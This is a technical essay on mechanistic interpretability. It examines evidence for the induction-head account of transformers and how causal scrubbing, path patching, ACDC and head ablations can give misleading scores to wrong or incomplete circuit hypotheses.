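$$0.641 \times 0.487 \times 0.533 \approx 0.17$$

but the joint score is 28.2%. With the same-position paths, the product is 35% and the joint score is 48.6%. The damage from corrupting all three inputs is smaller than the separate tests would suggest.

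Overlap between the failures could produce this. Suppose the induction heads affect two tokens equally, and corrupting either the queries or the keys removes the effect on the first token but not the second. Each separate test scores 50%, and so does the joint test, but the product of the separate scores is 25%. Errors can also cancel within a single token. If one corruption raises its loss by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.2, the joint change is only about 0.1. The absolute value is taken after these changes combine, so it prevents cancellation only between tokens.

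## Tests of the same account by other means

Misleading information from the second text can lower a score under causal scrubbing or path patching, and so can gaps in the hypothesis. Researchers have also tested the induction account in other ways, most of which don't use a second text.

### Writing the attention pattern by hand

Adam Scherlis, a researcher at Redwood, described one of these tests in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their 2022 paper. Redwood had reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models, and each model often had one previous-token head and one induction head. To check what a head did, the researchers replaced its attention scores with scores from a simple rule and ran the rest of the model normally. They compared the resulting change in loss with the change from ablating the head.

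The rule for the previous-token head was to attend only to the previous token, and it recovered 99% of the head's effect. The rule for the induction head was to attend to the first token of the text and to any token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The first token is included because attention weights add up to one, so a head with nothing to match still has to attend somewhere. This rule recovered about 65% of the head's effect, and adding matches on the last two tokens recovered another 10%.

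The 99% seems to conflict with the 79% that Redwood got when it scrubbed the keys. But both could be true of the same model, because the two tests leave different things in place. If we ignore layer norm and position vectors, the induction head's key at position $j$ is

$$k_j = W_K \Big( e_j + o^{0}_j + \sum_{h=1}^{7} o^{h}_j \Big)$$

where $e_j$ is the token's embedding, $o^0_j$ is the output of the previous-token head and the other terms are the outputs of the remaining first-layer heads. Scherlis's rule changes only $o^0_j$. The scrubbing test also takes $e_j$ and the other seven outputs from the partner text. Suppose that the previous-token head supplies 80% of the useful information in the keys and the other parts supply 20%. Overwriting the head's attention leaves that 20% alone and could recover nearly everything, while scrubbing removes it and recovers at most about 80%.

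The previous-token head occasionally attends to other tokens. Scrubbing also moves these departures to the wrong positions, while Scherlis's rule removes them. The 99% suggests that the departures do almost nothing to lower the loss, but it doesn't show that they are harmless at the wrong positions. The percentages also have different baselines, since one is a share of the previous-token head's effect on the whole model and the other is a share of the induction heads' effect.

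The result for the induction head is stronger evidence against the textbook account because this test is less strict than scrubbing. It checks only whether a rule describes where the head attends, so a query that came straight from the embedding would score the same as one that passed through eight other heads. Even so, exact matching on one token missed about a third of the effect. The gain from two-token matches fits Redwood's later result with three-token windows, but roughly a quarter of the effect remained unexplained.

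Scherlis's analysis of the weights gave more support to the textbook account of induction heads. The induction head's attention scores came mostly from K-composition with the previous-token head. The previous-token head copied token information into a separate subspace of the residual stream, and the induction head's query and key matrices mapped it back.

### Fitting two tokens into one vector

That separate subspace matters because the residual stream has limited capacity. At the first "ley" in the Dursley passage, a single vector of 256 numbers has to encode both "ley" and the "urs" before it. The induction head then has to pass "ley" through a value vector of 32 numbers, and the output has to single out "ley" from a vocabulary of 50,259 tokens.

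Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. By a rough calculation, if 50,000 tokens had random directions in 32 dimensions, a token's nearest neighbour would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.65 with it. With two induction heads and 64 dimensions, the figure would be about 0.49. The heads can still distinguish between tokens, but some of the signal for one token will also count towards others.

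The model could handle this in at least two ways. In one, "ley" occupies part of the residual stream, and the previous-token head writes a compressed version of "urs" into the rest. Heavy compression of "urs" does little harm, since the induction head only needs a rough match. But enough information about "ley" has to pass through the 32-dimensional bottleneck for the model to predict it.

In the second, the previous-token head subtracts the earlier token instead of storing it separately. Write $a$ for the vector of "urs" and $b$ for that of "ley". The stream at "ley" then contains $b - a$, which serves as both key and value. At the second "urs", the stream already contains $a$, so copying gives

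$$(b - a) + a = b$$

For this cancellation to work, $a$ has to pass through two heads without much distortion.

One experiment compared these hypotheses in a two-layer attention-only model distributed by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. This was probably Redwood's model, since the dimensions are the same and Nanda offers a copy of Redwood's model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under the name *redwood-attn-only-2l*.

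Each test sequence had ten random tokens, then A and B, then ten more random tokens and A again. For comparison, the experimenter shuffled everything except the final A, so that B almost never followed A. The "induction strength" is the difference in the log odds of B between the two versions:

$$S = \ln\frac{P_{\text{ind}}(B)}{1 - P_{\text{ind}}(B)} - \ln\frac{P_{\text{shuf}}(B)}{1 - P_{\text{shuf}}(B)}$$

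A strength of 3 means the original order multiplies the odds of B by about 20. Since B appears in both versions, a general tendency to repeat tokens from the text should largely cancel out.

The experimenter measured the average strength for 10,000 tokens, each in 256 sequences as A and another 256 as B. Nearly all the tokens scored fairly high, which makes it unlikely that the model saves space by supporting induction for only a small set of tokens. But the scores varied widely, whereas an ideal induction head would be equally strong for all tokens. The spread was about the same for A as for B. This counts against the first hypothesis, under which poor compression should matter more for B, the token the model has to output.

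The scrubbing results also give a reason to doubt the second hypothesis. If the head copied $b - a$, its value would need information about the earlier token, and replacing that information should noticeably reduce the effect. Yet when the values kept real information about only the attended token, 97% of the effect remained in Redwood's 2022 study and 86% under the stricter score of 2023.

In another 4,096 sequences, the experimenter looked at tokens whose unembedding vectors were close to that of B. Induction raised their odds too, by roughly half as much as those of B. This could be a sign of compression, but perfect copying would also raise their odds somewhat. A token's logit is the dot product of the final vector with that token's unembedding vector, so anything that points towards B's vector also points partly towards nearby ones.

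The strength fell sharply from B to its nearest neighbour, then only slightly from there to the fifteenth. Neither hypothesis predicts this. However, the cosine similarities might follow the same pattern, since a token always has a similarity of 1 with itself and its neighbours may all be about equally far away. The experiment gives good evidence that induction in this model is uneven across tokens, but it doesn't settle how the model stores tokens.

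### An automated search of the Redwood model

The previous tests started from a person's hypothesis about how induction works. In 2023, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, an algorithm that instead searches for a circuit by removing connections. The paper's induction experiments used Redwood's model.

The algorithm treats the model as a graph with 305 edges. This total is the sum of 216 edges into the queries, keys and values of the second-layer heads, 24 into those of the first-layer heads, 48 from the queries, keys and values to their heads, and 17 into the final output. Counted the same way, the textbook circuit needs only about 20 edges.

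ACDC measures damage with the KL divergence, which compares the full model's probabilities $P_G$ with the reduced model's probabilities $P_H$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) = \sum_t P_G(t) \ln \frac{P_G(t)}{P_H(t)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so unlike the log loss, this measure also registers changes among wrong tokens. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the whole graph and work backwards from the output.
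2. At each node, temporarily cut one incoming edge, replacing what it carries with its value on another text or with zero.
3. If this raises the average KL divergence by less than a chosen threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge, keeping all earlier cuts in place.

The researchers ran the search on 40 passages of 300 tokens. With a threshold of 0.5623, it found induction heads 1.5 and 1.6 and previous-token head 0.0, whether it replaced edges with values from other text or with zeros. Redwood had identified the same heads from attention patterns, so the agreement is good evidence that they are the main components.

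The search is much weaker evidence that nothing else contributes, mainly because its threshold is high. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that patching the paths under study changed the loss by 0.907 on average on their list of induction tokens. KL divergence is a different measure, but a cut that raises it by up to 0.56 is still large by comparison. A search at this threshold could easily discard the weaker routes that raised Redwood's scores.

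The choice of positions also favours a simple circuit. The researchers measured the divergence only at the second B in sequences of the form A B … A B, where copying gives the right answer. Redwood's list included places where the text continued in a new way. A connection that stops the model from copying when it shouldn't could matter there, but ACDC would probably remove it.

Redundant components cause another problem, which the paper demonstrates with a toy network. Two heads output $x$ and $y$, and a later layer computes

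$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1. When both do, cutting one changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. Cutting the other would now change the answer, so ACDC keeps it. The final circuit contains one head even though both took part.

When heads are redundant, the order of the search decides which one the search keeps. Order also mattered in the induction experiments, where the researchers got better results by going through the heads in each layer from the lowest number to the highest, the reverse of their usual order. Redwood's model may well have this kind of redundancy, since several first-layer heads pass the identity of the current token to the induction heads.

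As a control, the researchers scrambled the model's weights to destroy its ability to do induction and searched for circuits again. ACDC and two other methods came much closer to the original model's predictions on the trained network than on the scrambled one. The other two still made some progress on the scrambled network, particularly when they replaced activations with zeros, which suggests that they are more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that aren't there.

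### Longer and looser matches in larger models

Redwood needed longer matches to explain a model with sixteen heads. Olsson and colleagues had already noted that only the simplest induction heads match a single preceding token, and had often seen heads make a fuzzy match on several.

Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, looked for this kind of behaviour in five induction heads in layer 15 of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They first gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times. Every earlier repetition contained an equally good match, so the textbook account gives no reason to prefer one. But one head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another mostly to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. A fourth also attended to tokens around the match.

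They then scrambled the phrase in three ways and presented each version three times in random order. All three versions contained the same tokens, so the current token alone wasn't enough to tell which version it belonged to. Most of the heads still preferred the continuation from the matching version. The heads must have been using information about earlier tokens, as the induction heads in Redwood's model do.

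In one head, this preference appeared only after the first three phrases. Saanum and Schulz suggest that the head adapts over the course of the text, perhaps through some kind of error signal. A fixed rule that matches several tokens would begin to favour the right version as soon as that version reappeared, so a real delay would need a further explanation. But the evidence consists of attention patterns from variations on a single phrase, which don't show where the heads get their information or how much the preference improves predictions.

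Matches can also be inexact. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining attention heads and applies it to Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. In a poem, one head attends from "gleam" at the end of a line to the line break after "dream". There is no earlier "gleam" to match, so the head seems to match "gleam" with "dream" by sound and copy the line break that followed "dream".

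To see why, the researchers split the head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the model's activations that a separate network learned to identify. The largest contribution paired a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The largest contribution to the output was ordinary copying, in which the head attended to a line break and promoted a line break.

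This keeps the main idea of the textbook circuit, since the key still describes what came before the attended token. But the head matches on a property that many words share, and an embedding and one previous-token head probably can't work out where a line ends and what it rhymes with. Luger and colleagues found similar heads that match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and items in the same position in two lists. Early-layer heads more often copied literally, while middle-layer heads made looser matches.

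The rhyming head is approximate only in how it chooses where to attend. Scherlis had also observed approximate copying in the induction heads of small models, where similar tokens were partly interchangeable. The rhyme analysis examines one example in detail and shows which features contribute to the score, but it doesn't test what happens when they are removed.

### Removing the strongest induction heads

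Larger models also spread induction over many more heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured this with blocks of 128 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy. The "induction gain" is the average loss on the original block minus the average loss on the copy. GPT-2 Small has losses of 12.61 and 0.21, a gain of 12.40.

Wang picked the five heads in each model that attended most strongly to the token that induction would predict, and froze each head's output at its average value. In GPT-2 Small, loss on the second block rose to 7.65 while loss on the first barely changed, removing 60.8% of the gain. Across six models, the share removed ranged from 3.6% to 63.7%.

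Wang also removed larger groups of heads, chosen from the weights alone. For a head that writes to the residual stream through matrix $W$ and another that reads from it through matrix $R$, the strength of their connection is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is high when one head writes mainly in the directions that the other reads. A standard clustering algorithm sorted the heads into groups with many strong connections, and Wang removed the group that contained most or all of the five induction heads.

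| Model | Heads in group | Five strongest induction heads | Rest of the group | Whole group | Same number of random heads from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
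| Pythia 2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

(Figures above 100% mean that the repeated block became harder to predict than the first.)

The upper end of the range is unreliable because it comes from GPT-Neo, where removing 32 random heads eliminated 63.5% of the gain. Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence. Without GPT-Neo, the range is 3.6% to 60.8%.

These models may still use induction heads despite the low figures. GPT-2 Large has 720 heads, and many more than five of them may be induction heads. The selection also depends on attention patterns in random text, so it could miss heads that matter in other text. In a comment reply on *Some common confusion about induction heads*, its author reports that some heads in GPT-2 Small depend heavily on distant text yet score low on the usual induction measures.

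Wang's explanation is redundancy, and results from GPT-2 Small support it. Removing the five induction heads destroyed 60.8% of the gain, and removing the other 25 heads in the group destroyed 72.9%. These losses add up to far more than 100%, so some of the gain must depend on both sets. Among those 25 heads, removing only the previous-token head destroyed 1.9% of the gain and removing only the other 24 destroyed 13.5%. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%, far more than the two separate losses combined.

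The 1.9% figure is the hardest to reconcile with the textbook account. By Wang's measure, this previous-token head has the strongest K-composition with each of the five induction heads, so the weights suggest the arrangement that Elhage and colleagues described. If the induction heads depended on it alone for their keys, removing it would have destroyed nearly all their effect. Other heads in GPT-2 Small must be able to supply much of the same information. Freezing the head at its average, as Wang did, may also have made it easier for backup heads to compensate, and resampling it could well do more damage.

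## How a wrong or incomplete hypothesis can score well

Causal scrubbing tests only one prediction of a hypothesis, that making every swap it permits leaves the average loss unchanged, and this prediction can be true even when the hypothesis is false. Redwood Research acknowledged in 2022 that some wrong or incomplete hypotheses would pass, and *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) gives examples in which they do. The problem matters beyond induction because Barez and colleagues still listed causal scrubbing in 2026 as one of two popular ways to validate causal claims about circuits.

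### Errors that cancel

Scheurer and colleagues tested causal scrubbing on small hand-built graphs, so they knew the right explanation in advance. One graph adds four random digits in a fixed order, ((a + b) + c) + d. They wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order of the digits, and resampled 10,000 times for each.

Suppose an experimenter wrongly hypothesizes that the first node adds the first and third digits. On the input (3, 5, 2, 6), the experimenter may then replace the node's value with its value on (1, 9, 4, 0), because the first and third digits add up to 5 in both inputs. But the node really adds the first two digits, so its value changes from 8 to 10 and the total is off by 2.

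The method ranked the 24 hypotheses sensibly. The correct one had a loss (mean squared error) of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Exchanging the first two digits did not raise the loss, since a + b equals b + a. Other exchanges did, and the loss rose more when a hypothesis got more of the calculation wrong.

The same researchers built two cases where a false hypothesis passes. In one, the task is XOR, where the label is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The model is bad at this and just outputs the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it outputs the second bit, so the experimenter may replace each input with any other that has the same second bit.

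| Input | Label | Model's output | Original error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing changes the error on every input, but the average error stays at 0.5. Scheurer and colleagues count this as 100% of the loss recovered. Strictly, the percentage is undefined, because shuffled labels also give 0.5, so the formula divides zero by zero.

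In another example, a model adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high, so its average absolute error is 2.0. The last number is either −1 or +1, and the others are digits. The false hypothesis is that the last number is irrelevant. Replacing it at random has no effect half the time. A quarter of the time, +1 becomes −1, which cancels the model's error. In the other quarter, −1 becomes +1 and the error rises to 4. The average is still 2.0, compared with 6.0 for shuffled labels, so the false hypothesis scores 100%.

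Both models make mistakes, so scrubbing can improve their answers on some inputs. This is true of any language model, because none can predict every next token. In the Newport example, damaging the induction heads lowered the loss on "Jazz". Such gains can hide damage elsewhere, so cancellation could have inflated any of the 2022 induction scores. The score for the textbook claim about values, which fell sharply in the 2023 rerun, was probably inflated this way.

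### Leaving out a component that suppresses the behaviour

Some components suppress a behaviour in contexts where it would make predictions worse. Redwood Research's main post gives an example from the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to work out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Some heads copy names to the output, while "negative name mover" heads make the copied names less likely. On text where copying is right, the negative name mover heads only make the predictions worse, so a hypothesis can improve its score by leaving them out.

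Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without any copying has a loss of 3.0 on repeated text. The main copying path lowers the loss by 1.8, another path lowers it by 0.4, and a suppressing path raises it by 0.4, so the full model's loss is 1.2. If resampling a path only removes its effect, a hypothesis that includes just the main path also gives a loss of 1.2 and scores 100%, even though it omits the other two paths.

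The choice of examples matters because suppression is useful when copying would be a mistake, and a test with only successful repetitions can't measure that benefit. Redwood's list favours tokens after which induction helps, but the examples include places where the text continues in a new way, which reduces the risk of missing it.

The model's two-layer architecture further limits how much a hypothesis can gain by leaving out suppression. The induction heads are in the last layer, so no later head can read their output and counteract it. Other second-layer heads might suppress copying, but they ran on the real text in every 2022 experiment, so no hypothesis could gain by leaving them out. Suppression could still occur within the first layer's contributions to the induction heads. For example, part of a key might lower the attention to tokens that seldom recur, and a hypothesis that scrubbed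 this part could score too well on the selected tokens.

### Averaging away the noise

Suppose a model outputs the right answer plus random noise $n$, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the loss is the squared error, the noise costs $\sigma^2$ on average. An experimenter may rewrite $n$ as $n/2 + n/2$ without changing the output, treat the halves as two irrelevant nodes, and take them from two unrelated inputs. The variance of the new noise is

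$$\text{Var}\!\left(\frac{n' + n''}{2}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

The scrubbed model is less noisy than the real one. If $\sigma^2$ is 2, the scrubbed model's loss falls by 1, so the hypothesis can omit a component whose removal raises the loss by 1 and still score 100%.

Redwood Research's appendix describes this problem for polysemantic neurons, which represent more than one variable. If a neuron represents two variables, the model's estimate of each contains some interference from the other. Replacing all the interference with interference from another input reproduces its average harm to performance, but sampling pieces of it separately underestimates that harm. The main post reports that one of the parenthesis experiments had the same problem.

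The 2022 induction study is less vulnerable to this problem because it took all the replacements for each example from a single partner text, which kept the replaced parts correlated with one another. Swaps still broke the correlation between replaced parts and parts that were not replaced.

### A hypothesis that contains the answer

In the examples so far, a hypothesis scores better by leaving something out. It can also score better by including information that the model doesn't have. In the appendix's example, a game, a model receives a number and must predict the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. Half the rounds are EASY and half are HARD, and the model is given the type of each round.

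| Setting | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A guess is right half the time. It earns an average of 0.5 points in an EASY round and loses 5 in a HARD one, so the best strategy is to guess in EASY rounds and answer "I don't know" in HARD ones. A model that does this averages 0.25 points per round.

Now take the false hypothesis that the model gives its guess in EASY rounds and the *correct answer* in HARD rounds. Causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that has the same answer under the hypothesis. Suppose the round is HARD and the correct bit is 1:

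- Half the time, the replacement is another HARD number whose correct bit is 1. The model answers "I don't know" and scores 0.
- Half the time, it is an EASY number for which the model guesses 1. The model therefore outputs 1, which is correct for the original HARD round, and scores 10.

The average for HARD rounds rises from 0 to 5. The average for EASY rounds falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because half of their replacements are HARD inputs that produce "I don't know". Overall, the scrubbed model averages 2.625 points, more than ten times the real model's average.

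The choice of replacements supplies the correct answers, because the experimenter has to compute a HARD number's hash to find inputs that match it. Geiger and colleagues observe that causal scrubbing uses the interpretation only to choose inputs. Comparing the interpretation's own output with the model's would expose the mistake at once, since the two disagree on every HARD round.

A result ten times better than the original model's would look suspicious, but a smaller gain could offset a real omission in the hypothesis and leave its score close to 100%.

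This poses little risk to the induction scores. Only the fifth refinement chooses replacements that match on some feature, and its rule uses only tokens already in the text, so it can't reveal the next token.

### What the data and the format can't distinguish

If two features always occur together in the dataset, a hypothesis about one permits the same swaps as a hypothesis about the other, so both get the same score even if the model uses only one of the features. Features that usually occur together are almost as hard to separate. Redwood at first thought that two heads in the parenthesis model check whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A hypothesis based on this scored 88%, but the score alone would not have shown what was missing. The heads also seemed to check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and adding this to the hypothesis raised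 the score to 93%.

The fifth induction refinement has the same weakness. If head 0.0 responds to some broader property of common words and punctuation, a hypothesis based on Redwood's short list of exceptions could still improve the score.

Causal scrubbing also doesn't test how the model carries out the computation within a single node. If a hypothesis has one node that sorts a list, it gets the same score whether the model uses quicksort or mergesort. In the discussion of Scheurer and colleagues' post, one reply points out that a more detailed hypothesis can distinguish the two: if it divides quicksort into several nodes, a model that uses mergesort should fail the test. Redwood's induction hypotheses specify which tokens can reach a query or key, but not how the learned matrices compare them. The fourth refinement's score of 86% is therefore consistent with both exact matching and matching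 on loosely similar tokens.

Two methods that agree on the test data may also behave very differently on other data. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that an interpretation is only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it.

Some hypotheses are impossible to test this way because the dataset has no suitable replacements. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis that permits swaps only between texts with the same first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and the same surname at 13, 46 and 234. Web text probably contains only one such passage. Continuous features cause a similar problem because the algorithm only swaps values that are exactly equal, so it can't swap 0.500 for 0.501. Redwood calls this inconsistent, because researchers who insist on exact matches still accept hypotheses that preserve performance imperfectly. It tried a version in which hypotheses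 assign probabilities to swaps, but hadn't decided how to combine two such hypotheses.

### Comparing outputs as well as losses

An obvious remedy for cancellation is to compare the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original's. A commenter on Redwood Research's appendix showed why this is needed, using the example of a network that has learned to output sin *x*. If every label in the test data happens to be 0, sin *x* and cos *x* have the same mean squared error over a full cycle, 0.5, so a hypothesis under which the scrubbed model outputs cos *x* leaves the loss unchanged.

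One author replied that the experimenter chooses what to explain. Someone who wants to know why the network outputs sin *x* should measure the output's distance from sin *x*. Measuring the error against labels of 0 only tests an explanation of why the network does as badly as it does.

The main stated objection to comparing outputs is still that a hypothesis would have to explain the model's noise. A measure such as KL divergence penalises a hypothesis that captures everything useful but fails to reproduce random interference. If the aim is to learn why the model does well and whether it will keep doing well on new data, explaining the noise seems pointless.

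A commenter on Scheurer and colleagues' post disputed the last step, arguing that a rule with no net effect on one dataset may be essential on another, and that a leftover memorised circuit that is harmless now may ruin predictions later. Researchers who ignore such rules and circuits because the average loss doesn't change could badly misjudge how the model will generalise.

The evidence on induction supports the commenter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues discovered head 1.5's parroting partly by looking at changes in the loss on individual tokens, and this parroting is systematic behaviour rather than noise.

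Scheurer and colleagues recommend scoring each example separately, as the 2023 induction study did. This would detect the false hypothesis about their model that adds 2 to every sum, because scrubbing changes the model's error by 1.0 on average. The hypothesis would no longer score perfectly, but by a rough calculation for lists of four numbers it would still score about 77%, because the last number affects the total much less than the digits do.

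Nor do matching outputs show that a hypothesis has found every component. The author who answered the question about sin *x* gave the example of a network that computes

$$f(x) = \sin x + \sin x - \sin x$$

A hypothesis with a single sin *x* component reproduces the output exactly on every input and misses the other two.

### Letting an adversary add detail

Redwood's more ambitious remedy is to have an adversary propose a second hypothesis that includes structure the original ignores. The experimenter then permits only the swaps that both hypotheses allow. Redwood calls this combination of hypotheses a "join". If the score changes a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important.

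In the hash game, the adversary would add that the setting matters. This forbids swaps between EASY and HARD rounds, and the average falls from 2.625 back to 0.25. In the XOR example, the adversary could forbid all swaps when the second bit is 1. This removes the swaps that helped on average and leaves only the harmful ones, so the error rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

The adversary doesn't catch the model that adds 2, because however it divides up the inputs, random replacement within each group turns −1 into +1 exactly as often as it turns +1 into −1, and the average error stays at 2.0. Another suggestion in the discussion, using the single worst replacement every time, does catch it. If the last number is always +1, the error is 4 for half of the inputs and 2 for the others, an average of 3.0. But this wouldn't catch the XOR example, where fixing the first bit at either value leaves the error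 at 0.5. Scheurer and colleagues also expected a worst-case score to be less smooth and less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

Redwood thought in 2022 that an adversarial process was fairly likely to work, but it couldn't define the join of two hypotheses in general. The adversary, like the original researcher, must be free to rewrite the model's calculation. Two rewrites that give the same output on every input can divide the calculation into incompatible pieces, so there may be no single graph on which to apply both sets of restrictions. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to reason formally about neural networks, had worked on essentially the same problem without solving it.

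Redwood had hoped that checking an interpretation could resemble checking a mathematical proof by computer, but came to suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false interpretation. On this view, an explanation that passes the test is an argument that later findings may overturn.

In the 2023 induction study, adding the attended token to head 1.5's keys raised the score substantially, which was in effect an objection of this kind. No one has shown that further additions would leave the refined scores unchanged.

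### Comparing with random networks and random heads

Another way to judge a score is to run the same method where there is nothing to discover. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases where researchers got plausible explanations from networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

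A wrong or incomplete hypothesis can score well even when the method intervenes on the network, as circuit searches and tests based on causal abstraction do. One reason is redundancy. If either of two paths is sufficient for the behavior, a circuit that contains only one of them may still pass a faithfulness test.

Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies. If $k$ of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the estimated *p*-value is

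$$\hat{p} = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

Probes are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the controls, 20 versions of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the controls.

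A random two-layer network would have no working induction heads, so patching its heads would barely change the loss. The 0.053 gap in the 2022 study therefore distinguishes the trained model from a random one, but it doesn't show how much of the gap an arbitrary hypothesis would recover. Redwood could have tested this by scoring random sets of paths as large as those in each refinement, but it reports no such comparison.

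Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared heads chosen for their effect with randomly drawn heads. Huang set each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads to zero in turn while the model completed four-word sequences that had already appeared once. For the five heads with the largest effect on one half of the examples, zeroing reduced the log probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 on the other half. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets of other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen five.

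That is strong evidence that these heads affect copying, but weak evidence that copying is their function. When Huang also removed them on addition problems, the effect was smaller than on copying, but not significantly (*p* = 0.078), and a larger rerun gave weaker evidence of a difference (*p* = 0.274). In the smaller model DistilGPT2, the chosen heads did show an effect specific to copying. Four of the five heads chosen in GPT-2 Small are in the first two layers and one is in the last, whereas researchers have identified induction heads in the model's sixth layer. A large effect on a copying task therefore does not reliably show which heads do induction.

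The same study found that a plausible programming mistake can invalidate the experiment. Zeroing part of an attention layer's output after the model has mixed the heads together doesn't remove any one head. Results from the faulty version had almost no correlation with the correct ones (0.057), and the five heads it picked were all different from those the correct version picked.

Redwood chose heads 1.5 and 1.6 for their attention patterns rather than their effect on the loss, which avoids one source of bias. But the 2022 study doesn't include a matched comparison with other pairs of second-layer heads, or a second task to show how much of the 0.053 is specific to induction.

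### Why low scores are hard to read too

Scrubbing can also give a sound hypothesis a low score. If two parts of a network partly cancel each other's noise, sampling them separately destroys the cancellation. Suppose one part outputs the signal plus $n$ and the other outputs $-n$, where $n$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Replacing the second part's output with its value on another input leaves noise of $n - n'$, which has variance $2\sigma^2$, while the real model had no noise. Treating the second part as irrelevant therefore lowers the score, even though that part carries no information about the answer.

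Similarly, a more accurate description of the role of the heads that attend to copies of the current token raised the query score by ten points.

The score also depends on the kind of ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models whose training forces most of their weights to zero, so that their circuits are small enough to read. It validates those circuits with mean ablation, and acknowledges that they are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early tests, even one of causal scrubbing's two requirements was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test. The researchers argue that the weaker test loses little. If they are right, a low score under resampling is partly due to the strictness of the test, and the textbook hypothesis might score considerably higher than 35% under mean ablation. The 2022 study doesn't report a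 score under mean ablation.

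## What partial scores say about circuit explanations

A hypothesis scores well under causal scrubbing or path patching if the parts it names are enough to produce the behaviour, even if other parts also contribute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list this as a limitation of their 2023 study, since their score measures sufficiency rather than completeness.

### Enough parts or all the parts

In their example, a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical voters. Suppose there are five, and each computes the same yes-or-no answer from the text. To test a hypothesis that includes only three of them, the experimenter gives those three the real text and the other two an unrelated one. The three always agree, so they form a majority and the output never changes. The hypothesis scores 100% even though it omits two working voters.

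A hypothesis that names only two of the five voters scores 0%. The other three all read the same unrelated text, so they agree with one another and outvote the two. The output is then the same as if all five had read the unrelated text. A hypothesis that names three of the voters scores 100%, so the score doesn't measure the share of voters that a hypothesis includes.

In a more realistic version, several correlated heuristics add up to *z*, and a sigmoid turns *z* into a probability that levels off near 0 and 1. Suppose there are four heuristics, each adding 2 to *z* when it favours the right answer and subtracting 2 when it doesn't. If all four favour the right answer, *z* is 8 and the loss is 0.0003. If patching flips one, *z* is 4 and the loss is 0.018. If patching flips all four, *z* is −8 and the loss is 8.0. On such an input, a hypothesis that leaves out one heuristic explains 99.8%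 of the change while missing a quarter of the mechanism.

A low score is stronger evidence that an explanation is incomplete than a high score is that it is complete, provided the patching itself does little harm. The parts named in the textbook hypothesis weren't sufficient, so it must be missing something. The refined hypotheses were nearly sufficient, but they could still omit parts that matter.

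One way to test completeness is to disable the same part in the circuit and in the whole model and compare their outputs. In the voting example, suppose the experimenter patches one of the three named voters. The circuit then has two real votes and three from the unrelated text, so its output follows the unrelated text. The full model still has four real votes and gives the right answer. This difference reveals the two voters the circuit leaves out. Redwood Research notes that the 2022 study of how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects had criteria for catching redundant parts with similar roles. Neither of Redwood's induction studies reports a test like this, though it would have been useful because several first-layer heads give the induction heads the identity of the current token.

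### Several circuits for one behaviour

Any three of the five voters are sufficient, so ten equally small circuits get a perfect score. When scores are equal, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prefer the hypothesis with fewer paths. That is a sensible default, but here it ranks ten incomplete circuits above the only complete one and does not distinguish among the ten.

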